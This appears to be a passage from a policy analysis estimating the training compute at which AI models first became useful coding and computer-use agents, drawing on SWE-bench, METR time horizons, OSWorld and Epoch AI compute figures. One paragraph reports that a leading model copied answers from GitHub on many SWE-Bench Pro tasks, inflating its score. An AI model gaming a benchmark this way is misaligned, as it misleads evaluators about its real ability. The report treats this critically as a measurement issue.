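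For SWE-agent, C′ can't be estimated. No model in the paper came close to 12.47% with retrieval alone, and the available scores don't form a usable curve. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval, even though Epoch estimates that it had less training compute. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agents because a language model on its own can't do some of the tasks at all.

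A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing curve. Going from 1.31% to 12.47% multiplies the odds of solving a task by r ≈ 10.7. Suppose that ten times the training compute would multiply those odds by k. Then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(log r / log k).

SWE-agent was equivalent to about 11 times the training compute if k is 10, and about 140 times if k is 3. Without a measurement of k, there is no good reason to prefer either number.

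### METR's measurement of 2024

METR tested the gains directly, on 195 tasks from 12 families. In some tasks the agent had to build a small web server or repair a broken one, and in others it had to answer questions that needed research. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

GPT-4 straight from pretraining completed 5% of the tasks with the basic agent. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30% with the same agent. METR then spent considerable effort on the scaffold, adding tools for editing, browsing and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a fine-tuned copy picked the best one. This brought the score to 38%, a rise of 8 points that was not statistically significant.

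Post-training therefore added about three times as many points as the scaffold work. METR notes that this gain was comparable to the whole difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If Davidson and colleagues are right that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute, OpenAI's post-training had a compute-equivalent gain of very roughly 10 on these tasks. This estimate could be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which inflates the gain from post-training, but it also put less work into GPT-3.5 Turbo, which exaggerates the gap between that model and GPT-4 and so lowers the estimate.

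The 8-point gain is compatible with SWE-agent's ninefold improvement because the two were measured from different starting points. METR's basic agent could already run commands in a loop, like the plain shell in the SWE-agent paper, and SWE-agent scored 7 points higher than that shell on Lite. The similarity of these gains suggests that the large jump came when the model could act at all, and that later refinements added less. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once competent post-training has taught the model to act, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

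### Scaffold gains on newer models

Later evidence on issue repair mostly supports METR. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 77.6% with OpenHands, a full-featured scaffold, and 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python around a plain shell. Opus 4.5's closeness to the maximum score only partly explains the smaller gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of solving a task more than doubled between its worst and best scaffolds, while Opus 4.5's odds were about 5% higher with OpenHands than with mini-SWE-agent.

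*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same trend in the public leaderboard. OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent shrinks from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. Post-training is a likely explanation, because a model that has practised thousands of repairs in a shell has less need for a special edit command or a syntax checker.

METR has also compared the commercial scaffolds with its own. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Anthropic's Claude Code and with a simple loop, and GPT-5 did no better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold. Neither difference was significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real use came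 from these two products, and that METR's own software is almost certainly worse. Both papers could be partly right. As METR points out, people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, which doesn't happen in its tests.

Outside issue repair, the gains from better scaffolds don't reliably shrink as models become more capable. Hu and colleagues ran ten open-weight models with both a simple and a complex scaffold. For writing whole programs and for open-ended work in a code repository, only the more capable models could reliably use the complex scaffold.

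*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested how much the scaffold affects a model's score on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing and reading files. Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but this was wrong on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 points. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if they are counted as failures. The weakest scaffold also had a different web tool, so the design of the scaffold's loop may not explain the whole gap.

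A badly matched scaffold can still cut a strong model's score by half or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 fell from 46% with SWE-agent to 12% with a general-purpose scaffold, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models, using that general-purpose scaffold as the baseline. In the best cases, switching to a specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, but on GAIA the switch helped some models and hurt others.

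Testing a model with only one scaffold, even a good one, can miss skills that the model has. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports results on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research from its code. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task with at least one scaffold, but different tasks may need different scaffolds, and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to pick.

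Some apparent gains come from access to the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model succeeded on only 237 of those tasks. On their cleaned benchmark, the choice of scaffold changed the cost of open-weight models more than their accuracy.

### Whether GPT-4 could have been a useful agent

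On the published scores, GPT-4 stayed below a useful level with every scaffold anyone tried, so a sceptic could say that the gains from better scaffolds don't matter for this model. CodeR's 28.3% on Lite is well short of half, and while Lite and Verified are different sets, OpenAI found only a modest difference between them with GPT-4o. GPT-4's time horizon is even further off, at 3.5 minutes against the one-hour level. Even the top of METR's interval, 6.9 minutes, is less than a quarter of the half-hour that a generous reading would accept. Starace notes that METR regards its horizons as lower bounds, because it tuned its scaffolds carefully for only two models, but closing a gap this large would take an extraordinary scaffold.

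The sceptic's case is weaker for the next model, GPT-4o, for which Epoch imputes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice its estimate for GPT-4. In August 2024 OpenAI got 33.2% on Verified with GPT-4o and the best open-source scaffold it tried. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on Lite, and the best solved 147 of the 300 issues, or 49%. Together the five solved 184, though that total reflects five attempts at each issue. GPT-4 itself may also have been capable of more. Outsiders never had its weights, and METR could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's limited service, so nobody outside the company could give it the heavy training in agent work that later models received.

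GPT-4 Turbo's first SWE-bench score was too low by a factor of nine, but even after the correction the model was not a useful coding agent. Underestimating a model in this way matters much more when the model is closer to being a useful agent. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Someone who relied on the lower score would have identified a later model as the first useful coding agent, so a compute cap needs a margin for this error.

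## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet: the first useful coding agents

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4, and an upgraded model under the same name in October. An agent using the October version was the first to solve half of SWE-bench Verified. The model's estimated training compute was less than twice GPT-4's. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the one-hour time horizon.

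### Half of SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.4% of 500 problems (167) and the October version solved 49.0% (245). Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* has more results for the same models, including scores on a private set of coding tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

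| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic's own coding tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.2% | 38% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | 33.4% | 64% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.6% | 74% | 80.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | 49.0% | 78% | 90.5% |

Anthropic ran all four models on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold, which consisted of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. It was about as simple as the plain shell GPT-4 Turbo had used. To change a file, the model gave the exact text to replace, and the edit failed unless that text occurred exactly once. The model followed no fixed sequence of steps and worked until it ended the attempt itself or filled its context window. Many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

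Anthropic designed this scaffold for the October version, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the June version, but it does hold the scaffold constant. An earlier survey attributed the range of 33.6% to 53.6% for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" to different scaffolds. That range may mix the two versions, in which case part of the difference came from the model.

Anthropic's engineers also read the attempts and found that the October version corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating one mistake. This is the developer's own impression, not supported by a count. But GPT-4 had been weak at recovering from errors, so the change is consistent with the scores.

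A score of 49.0% is five problems short of half. With 500 problems, chance alone could move the result by about four points either way, so the shortfall means little. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reports that the OpenHands scaffold solved 53.0% with the October version, in a leaderboard entry dated 29 October 2024. The best entry on the leaderboard was 45.2% when Anthropic released the model on 22 October, so agents passed half within a week.

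The broken tests in the benchmark make the date less certain. A score of about 42% may correspond to solving half of the problems with valid tests, and the 45.2% entry had already passed that before the October version was released. Anthropic doesn't name the system or the model behind that entry. Counting it would move the date slightly earlier, but would change the compute only if the system ran on a model of a different size.

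### One pretraining run or two

Anthropic has never said plainly whether it pretrained the model again between June and October, so it is unclear how much compute the 15.6-point rise took. If both versions share one pretraining run, post-training alone raised the share of problems solved from a third to half, probably with a small fraction of the original compute.

Several facts suggest that both versions came from the same training run. Both have a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced on the same day as the October version, has a cutoff of July. The price and speed didn't change either. The MMLU score went from 90.4% to 90.5%, although scores were already so high that the test might not show an improvement. Scores on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics rose by six or seven points, less than half the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

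In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, however, Anthropic's chief executive attributed the jump in programming ability to changes "across the board", in pretraining as well as post-training. He also said that a company can improve its pretraining and quickly produce a better model of the same size. That could describe the October version, but he was talking about the difficulty of naming models in general, and his answer about programming might refer to the whole step from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5.

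A single shared run seems somewhat more likely, but no public evidence settles the question. The answer matters little for a cap, because a second full run of the same size would leave each version's training compute about the same. The October version would have a larger total only if Anthropic had continued pretraining from the June model, and even a doubling would be within the error of the outside estimates.

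### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the one-hour horizon

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a program that lets the model search a codebase, edit files, run tests and submit changes from a terminal. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the model can answer immediately or first reason for up to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic describes the model without the extra reasoning as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not establish whether the two share any pretraining.

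Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI* reports 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertises 70.3%, which Anthropic got with a custom scaffold. Both scores are well above 50%, and the eight-point gap is another reason to check how a developer ran the test.

METR's estimate of a 60-minute time horizon, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes, makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet the first model to reach the second coding level. METR has measured this model repeatedly:

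- Kwa and colleagues (2025), in the paper that introduced the time horizon, put it at around 50 minutes.
- METR later gave 56 minutes on the original tasks, and 59 on the same tasks with new software to run them.
- On the enlarged set of tasks, a comparison of the old and new software gave 56 and 57 minutes.

The results agree well, so the software and random variation between runs appear to matter little for this model. Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, since METR calculates the interval by estimating how the result would vary with different tasks as well as different runs. The true horizon is about equally likely to be above or below 60 minutes.

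Earlier models scored considerably lower. *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's original figures, gives 18.7 minutes for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.0 minutes for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released that September. With a threshold of half an hour, one might pick a model from late 2024, which would move the date by a few months.

### The compute behind both models

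Anthropic has not published the size of these models or the amount of data used to train them. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the lower figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't mean that it took less compute.

Epoch imputed the training compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, which makes it partly circular as evidence here. The true value could be as low as 7 × 10^24 FLOP or as high as 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the outer ends of the method's error range. The figure also can't be used to distinguish the June and October versions of the model, because the benchmarks behind it include MMLU, on which the two versions' scores barely differed.

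The imputed figure may be too high. Epoch thinks Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably more compute-efficient than the Llama 3 series. It left less efficient models out of the fit for that reason, but this may not lower the estimate enough. Epoch's notes on a later model, Claude Opus 4, give a likely range of 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the imputed figure is near the top of that range.

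Cost is separate evidence. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train". He said it was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024.

Taking "a few" as two to five, the cost was 20 to 50 million dollars. How much compute that bought depends on the price:

- At MIRI's October 2025 price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, it would buy 2 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
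- At 200,000 dollars for 10^23 FLOP, which is at the low end of what Rahman and colleagues gave for December 2023, it would buy 1 to 2.5 × 10^25.
- At 500,000 dollars for 10^23 FLOP, it would buy only 4 × 10^24 to 10^25.

The older prices are closer to the date of the training, but a company renting tens of thousands of chips pays less than the list price, so it gets more FLOP per dollar. Amodei's figure may also cover more than the final run. A value between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP fits most of this evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably above the European threshold of 10^25, though the higher 2023 prices make this less certain.

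Amodei also denied a rumour that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the help of a larger or more expensive model. If that is right, the total isn't missing the training compute of an undisclosed teacher model, and the stricter accounting that Casper and colleagues propose would give much the same number.

The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is again what Anthropic says about cost. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had described the model as part of a new generation trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic then contacted him to say that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch used these remarks to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central figure of 3.4 × 10^25, which is about the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Nothing in the remarks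 favours that figure over 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25, so it is best read as a label for the range.

Anthropic's wording also rules out less than it seems to. Mollick was sorting models by order of magnitude, so Anthropic could truthfully have said the same about a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It also had a commercial interest in making the statement, because Mollick's article presented Claude as the product of a far larger run and Anthropic was promising bigger models. Still, training with 10^26 FLOP for a few tens of millions of dollars would have required prices well below MIRI's later ones, so the compute and cost claims support each other.

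Reinforcement learning probably adds little to the total. A month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending small amounts on it and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Even several million dollars would be a modest share of the model's cost.

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so by its central figures the first useful coding agents took about 1.7 times as much compute. Over the same period the time horizon rose 17-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 60. The estimates are uncertain enough that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have taken less compute than GPT-4. Someone who thought in 2023 that GPT-4 was a poor agent but larger models might be good ones could have proposed a limit at GPT-4's level. That limit might not have stopped either Claude model.

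### Computer use

The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the first working public demonstration of computer use. Developers could send it screenshots, and it returned mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld using only screenshots, with an interval of 11.3% to 18.5%. The next-best system had scored 7.8%, slightly less than an agent would score by marking every task as impossible.

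These runs allowed 15 steps per task. With 50 steps and a better prompt, the score rose to 22%. On office software it rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, but on tasks that cross several programs it rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and listed scrolling, dragging and zooming as problems.

So the same model, with the same training compute, completed about half of its coding benchmark but less than a quarter of its computer use benchmark. Computer use was a new skill and may have received little training. Amodei said at the time that Claude could already interpret images, and that teaching it where to click had not taken much more training.

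OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the customer's behalf. OpenAI reported that Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, about half the computer science students' score, and described the model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a good estimate of the model's training compute. If OpenAI built it on GPT-4o's pretraining, the total would be roughly the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch imputes to GPT-4o, plus an unknown amount for the reinforcement learning.

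Systems first scored above 50% on OSWorld in the summer of 2025. CoAct-1, a research agent that combined several OpenAI models, including o3, had a reported score of about 60% in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, was the first single model from a major developer to clearly pass 50%. InfoQ's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified, Extends Coding Focus beyond 30 Hours* (2025) lists computer use among the model's major improvements, and Anthropic reported a score of 61.4% on OSWorld-Verified. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had reached 42.2% in May.

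| Level | First to reach it | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version, with OpenHands | October 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 (Epoch AI, imputed) |
| One-hour time horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25, range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 (Epoch AI, from cost) |
| First working demonstration of computer use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | October 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 (Epoch AI, imputed) |
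| Half of OSWorld | CoAct-1, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | No direct estimate |

The closest available estimate for the last row is Epoch's 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch labels this speculative, so the true value could lie anywhere between 1.6 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^27. Epoch gives no figure for o3, but believes it was above 10^25. The evidence for calibrating a cap on computer use is therefore much weaker than for coding, and the compute at which the skill first appeared is not known.

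Agents became useful for coding almost a year before they became useful for computer use, so coding gives the earlier warning. A cap meant to prevent computer use and based on the compute of late-2024 models would have seemed to leave a wide safety margin, because the best of those models failed more than three quarters of the computer-use tasks. The compute figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 are too imprecise to show whether the later success needed more compute or only more practice at using a computer.

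### Real use and its limits

In the November 2024 interview, Amodei said that some of Anthropic's strongest engineers had not found any company's earlier models useful. He said the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first to save them time, in some cases on work that would have taken hours. By that test, the first useful model came four months before any agent solved half of SWE-bench Verified.

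Customers' reports from October 2024 are similar. Replit, which makes a tool for building software, was using the October version to operate and check apps while its own agent was still writing them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used the October version too, to evaluate other AI systems. Some early users of the computer use feature were trying tasks that required dozens or even hundreds of steps, though Anthropic doesn't say how often these succeeded.

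Anthropic reported that in early testing, Claude Code finished tasks in a single pass that normally take at least 45 minutes by hand. That is consistent with METR's horizon, but "in early testing" could mean a few successes among many failures. Mollick, who doesn't work for Anthropic, got a working time-travel game from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two short prompts and no programming. His examples show that the model was useful to a non-programmer. They are weaker evidence that it could work autonomously, because writing a small program from scratch is easier than changing a large one.

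Testimony of this sort is weaker than it sounds. The best evidence for this is METR's early 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers, most of whom used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, took about 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic's engineers could have made the same mistake.

The trial doesn't show that the agents were useless. The developers knew their projects well, had high standards for what they would accept, and mostly worked alongside the model instead of handing over whole tasks. An agent that is slower than an expert on the expert's own code can still be useful to someone who doesn't know the code or can't program. The benchmark results are still more relevant to a cap on autonomous agents, because they cover tasks that a model finished without help.

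### Other candidates for the first useful agent

Cognition announced Devin as the first AI software engineer in March 2024, seven months before the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Devin planned its work, used a shell, an editor and a browser, and solved 13.86% of a sample from the full SWE-bench without help, an impressive jump at the time. SWE-agent soon reached 12.47% on the full set with an unmodified GPT-4 Turbo, so a GPT-4 model with a decent scaffold could come close to Devin's score. Cognition didn't disclose Devin's underlying model. If it was a version of GPT-4, counting Devin as the first useful agent lowers the compute at which useful agents first appeared only to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

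The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a better claim to being the first useful coding agent, based on the engineers' reports. Choosing it would change the date by four months but barely change the compute. Which of these models came first matters little for setting a cap, because all of them probably took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, is the exception. It solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, more than the June version of the larger Sonnet, even though it scored almost ten points lower on MMLU. OpenHands added four points to the October version of Sonnet, and the same gain would have taken Haiku past half of the sound problems. Haiku isn't among the 33 models that Epoch believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and no one outside Anthropic has a reliable figure for its training compute. Amodei's denial about larger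 models covered only Sonnet, so Haiku may have learned partly from a larger model whose compute a strict count would include. If it didn't, a nearly useful coding agent may have existed below the European threshold in late 2024.

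## GPT-4.5, Grok 3, o3 and GPT-5: larger pretraining against more post-training

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lower on general knowledge than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, but it fixed more bugs. One explanation is that an agent's competence depends less on the size of the pretraining run than on what the developer does afterwards. That would make a cap on total FLOP less effective, because pretraining has used most of the compute and post-training has used little.

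In 2025, developers tried both larger pretraining and more post-training. OpenAI did a much larger pretraining run for GPT-4.5, as did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for Grok 3. For o1, o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI added reinforcement learning to a mid-sized base model, meaning the model at the end of pretraining.

Most of the compute figures in the table come from Epoch AI. The developers reported the SWE-bench Verified scores themselves, each using the scaffold it preferred. The time horizons are METR's measurements on its original tasks, used here so that the models are comparable.

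| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | SWE-bench Verified | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25, imputed | 30.7% | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, imputed; more likely 1 to 5 × 10^26 | 38.0% | about 30, early version |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | – | 110 |
| o1 | December 2024 | no figure | 48.9% | 39 |
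| o3-mini | January 2025 | probably below 10^25 | 61.0% | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | probably below 6 × 10^25 | 69.1% | 94 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^25, very uncertain | 74.9% | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 72.5% | 80 |

By these numbers, more pretraining compute doesn't produce a better agent. GPT-5 has a longer time horizon than Grok 4 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, although METR's confidence intervals for the two overlap. But several of the compute figures are poorly supported, and the models differ in more than the size of their pretraining runs.

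### Epoch's two accounts of GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 comes from its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch imputed it from benchmark scores. In October 2025, for an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch used different evidence, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, to estimate that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5. Epoch said it knew more about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP, and it gave no new total.

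The total can still be estimated from the chips. An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the smaller cluster would do 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP over the shorter period, and the larger one would do 4.9 × 10^26 over the longer period. This range should replace the imputed figure because the October evidence is newer and more direct.

It also fits the common guess that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be 2.1 × 10^26. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* bases the factor of ten on five times the parameters and twice the data, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed. The imputed figure is still barely possible, because the smaller cluster would have done only 4.6 × 10^25 at 15% utilisation, the lowest rate that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining in a 2026 analysis.

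Epoch's imputed training compute for GPT-4.5 may be too low because Epoch fitted its curves to models that were all at least as compute-efficient as Llama 3. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a Substack post by tmychow, extrapolated from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute would predict, or a little better. If GPT-4.5 is only about as efficient as Llama 3, a curve fitted to more efficient models will underestimate its compute.

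In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* named Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 finished training in September 2024, so OpenAI may have passed 10^26 first, even though it released the model ten days after Grok 3. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is firmer than its estimate for GPT-4.5 because it is based on training time, hardware and xAI's own statements. Outsiders still disagree about the size of xAI's training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions a claim that xAI had reached 10^27 FLOP, calls it dubious, and notes other estimates closer to 10^26.

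### What the larger pretraining runs bought

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that the model scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.3 points more than GPT-4o, with probably several times the training compute. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49.0% four months earlier. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

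OpenAI's comparison included o3-mini, a small reasoning model, which scored 61.0% on SWE-bench. Epoch thinks the small o-series models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP because of their size. If so, a model under the European threshold passed 50% on SWE-bench in January 2025. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether o3-mini learned from a larger model's outputs, and counting that model's training compute might put o3-mini well above the threshold. The 61.0% is also OpenAI's best internal result for o3-mini, and a user with an ordinary scaffold might not have matched it.

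The ranking reverses on SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance software jobs. GPT-4.5 completed 32.6% of the jobs, GPT-4o 23.3% and o3-mini 10.8%. The jobs GPT-4.5 completed were worth about $186,000, and those o3-mini completed about $90,000. So o3-mini was much better at short repairs with clear tests and much worse at a more varied set of jobs, while SWE-bench alone would suggest that GPT-4.5's larger base added almost nothing. This is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning had improved a narrow set of skills in a small base model. A single benchmark can't establish that explanation, and the scaffold may have suited some models better than others.

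GPT-4.5's post-training also put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave it fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, like GPT-4o, but none of the reasoning training that o1 and o3-mini had. OpenAI wrote that models like GPT-4.5 would become "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents", but it never released a reasoning model that it described as built on GPT-4.5. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI quietly retired the model. There are no public results from applying o3's training to GPT-4.5's base, which would be the most useful experiment.

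### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI chose to use less compute mostly because of cost and time. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, developers could now match a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch calls the factor of ten rough because it is based on little data and varies by benchmark.

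OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5. But a larger model is slower to run through practice tasks, so every experiment would have cost more, and OpenAI also lacked enough good tasks. Anthropic was ahead in coding at the time, which gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months.

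Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued in Axios that pretraining wasn't the best place to spend compute in 2025, because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. His argument is about where to spend additional compute, and it leaves open how good o1 would have been with a weak base model. McGrew has also written that "pre-training isn't dead".

The figure of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 depends on assumptions about its base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base. Epoch also assumes this base for the o-series and estimates that their reasoning training used 1% to 30% as much compute as the base. Adding 30% to GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 gives 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 probably had more reinforcement learning than o3, so its total could be higher, though Epoch thinks it very likely stayed below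 GPT-4.5's.

OpenAI has not confirmed the shared base. GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is about a year later than the original GPT-4o's, so OpenAI probably did at least some further pretraining on newer text. If that run was large, less of GPT-5's improvement came from post-training than SemiAnalysis thinks.

### Reinforcement-learning compute

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case from early 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, cost around a million dollars and generated about two trillion tokens of answers. The compute was about 20% of that used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3. R1's benchmark scores are very close to o1's, so Epoch treats it as a rough guide to o1.

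Other reasoning models used far less compute for reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1-405B, the Meta model it started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01% of its base model's pretraining compute. But Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned these models on worked solutions, many generated by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini respectively. The figures therefore show how much compute it takes to copy reasoning from a model that already has it. Developing reasoning without such a model probably takes an amount closer to R1's.

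OpenAI then scaled up reinforcement learning quickly. Its announcement of o3 included a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, against training compute, and o3 had ten times as much compute as o1. The chart doesn't label this compute as reinforcement learning, but Epoch argues convincingly that it probably is. The earliest version of o1 on the chart already scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible if that were all its training compute.

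If o1's reinforcement learning took as much compute as R1's, o3's took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 16% of Epoch's figure for GPT-4o. Another tenfold increase would have raised that to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4o's pretraining run.

xAI seems to have got there by July 2025. At the launch of Grok 4, the company said that it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for Grok 3's reasoning version, which made that stage about as large as pretraining. This is xAI's own account, and it sits awkwardly with the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP at which Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total. If Grok 4 had Grok 3's base and an equal amount of reinforcement learning, the total would be about 9 × 10^26.

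Part of the gap could come from measuring chip time instead of FLOP. During reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time generating answers, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, if both stages used the same chips for the same length of time, reinforcement learning would account for one third of their combined FLOP. A cap in FLOP therefore gives reinforcement learning less weight than its share of the cost.

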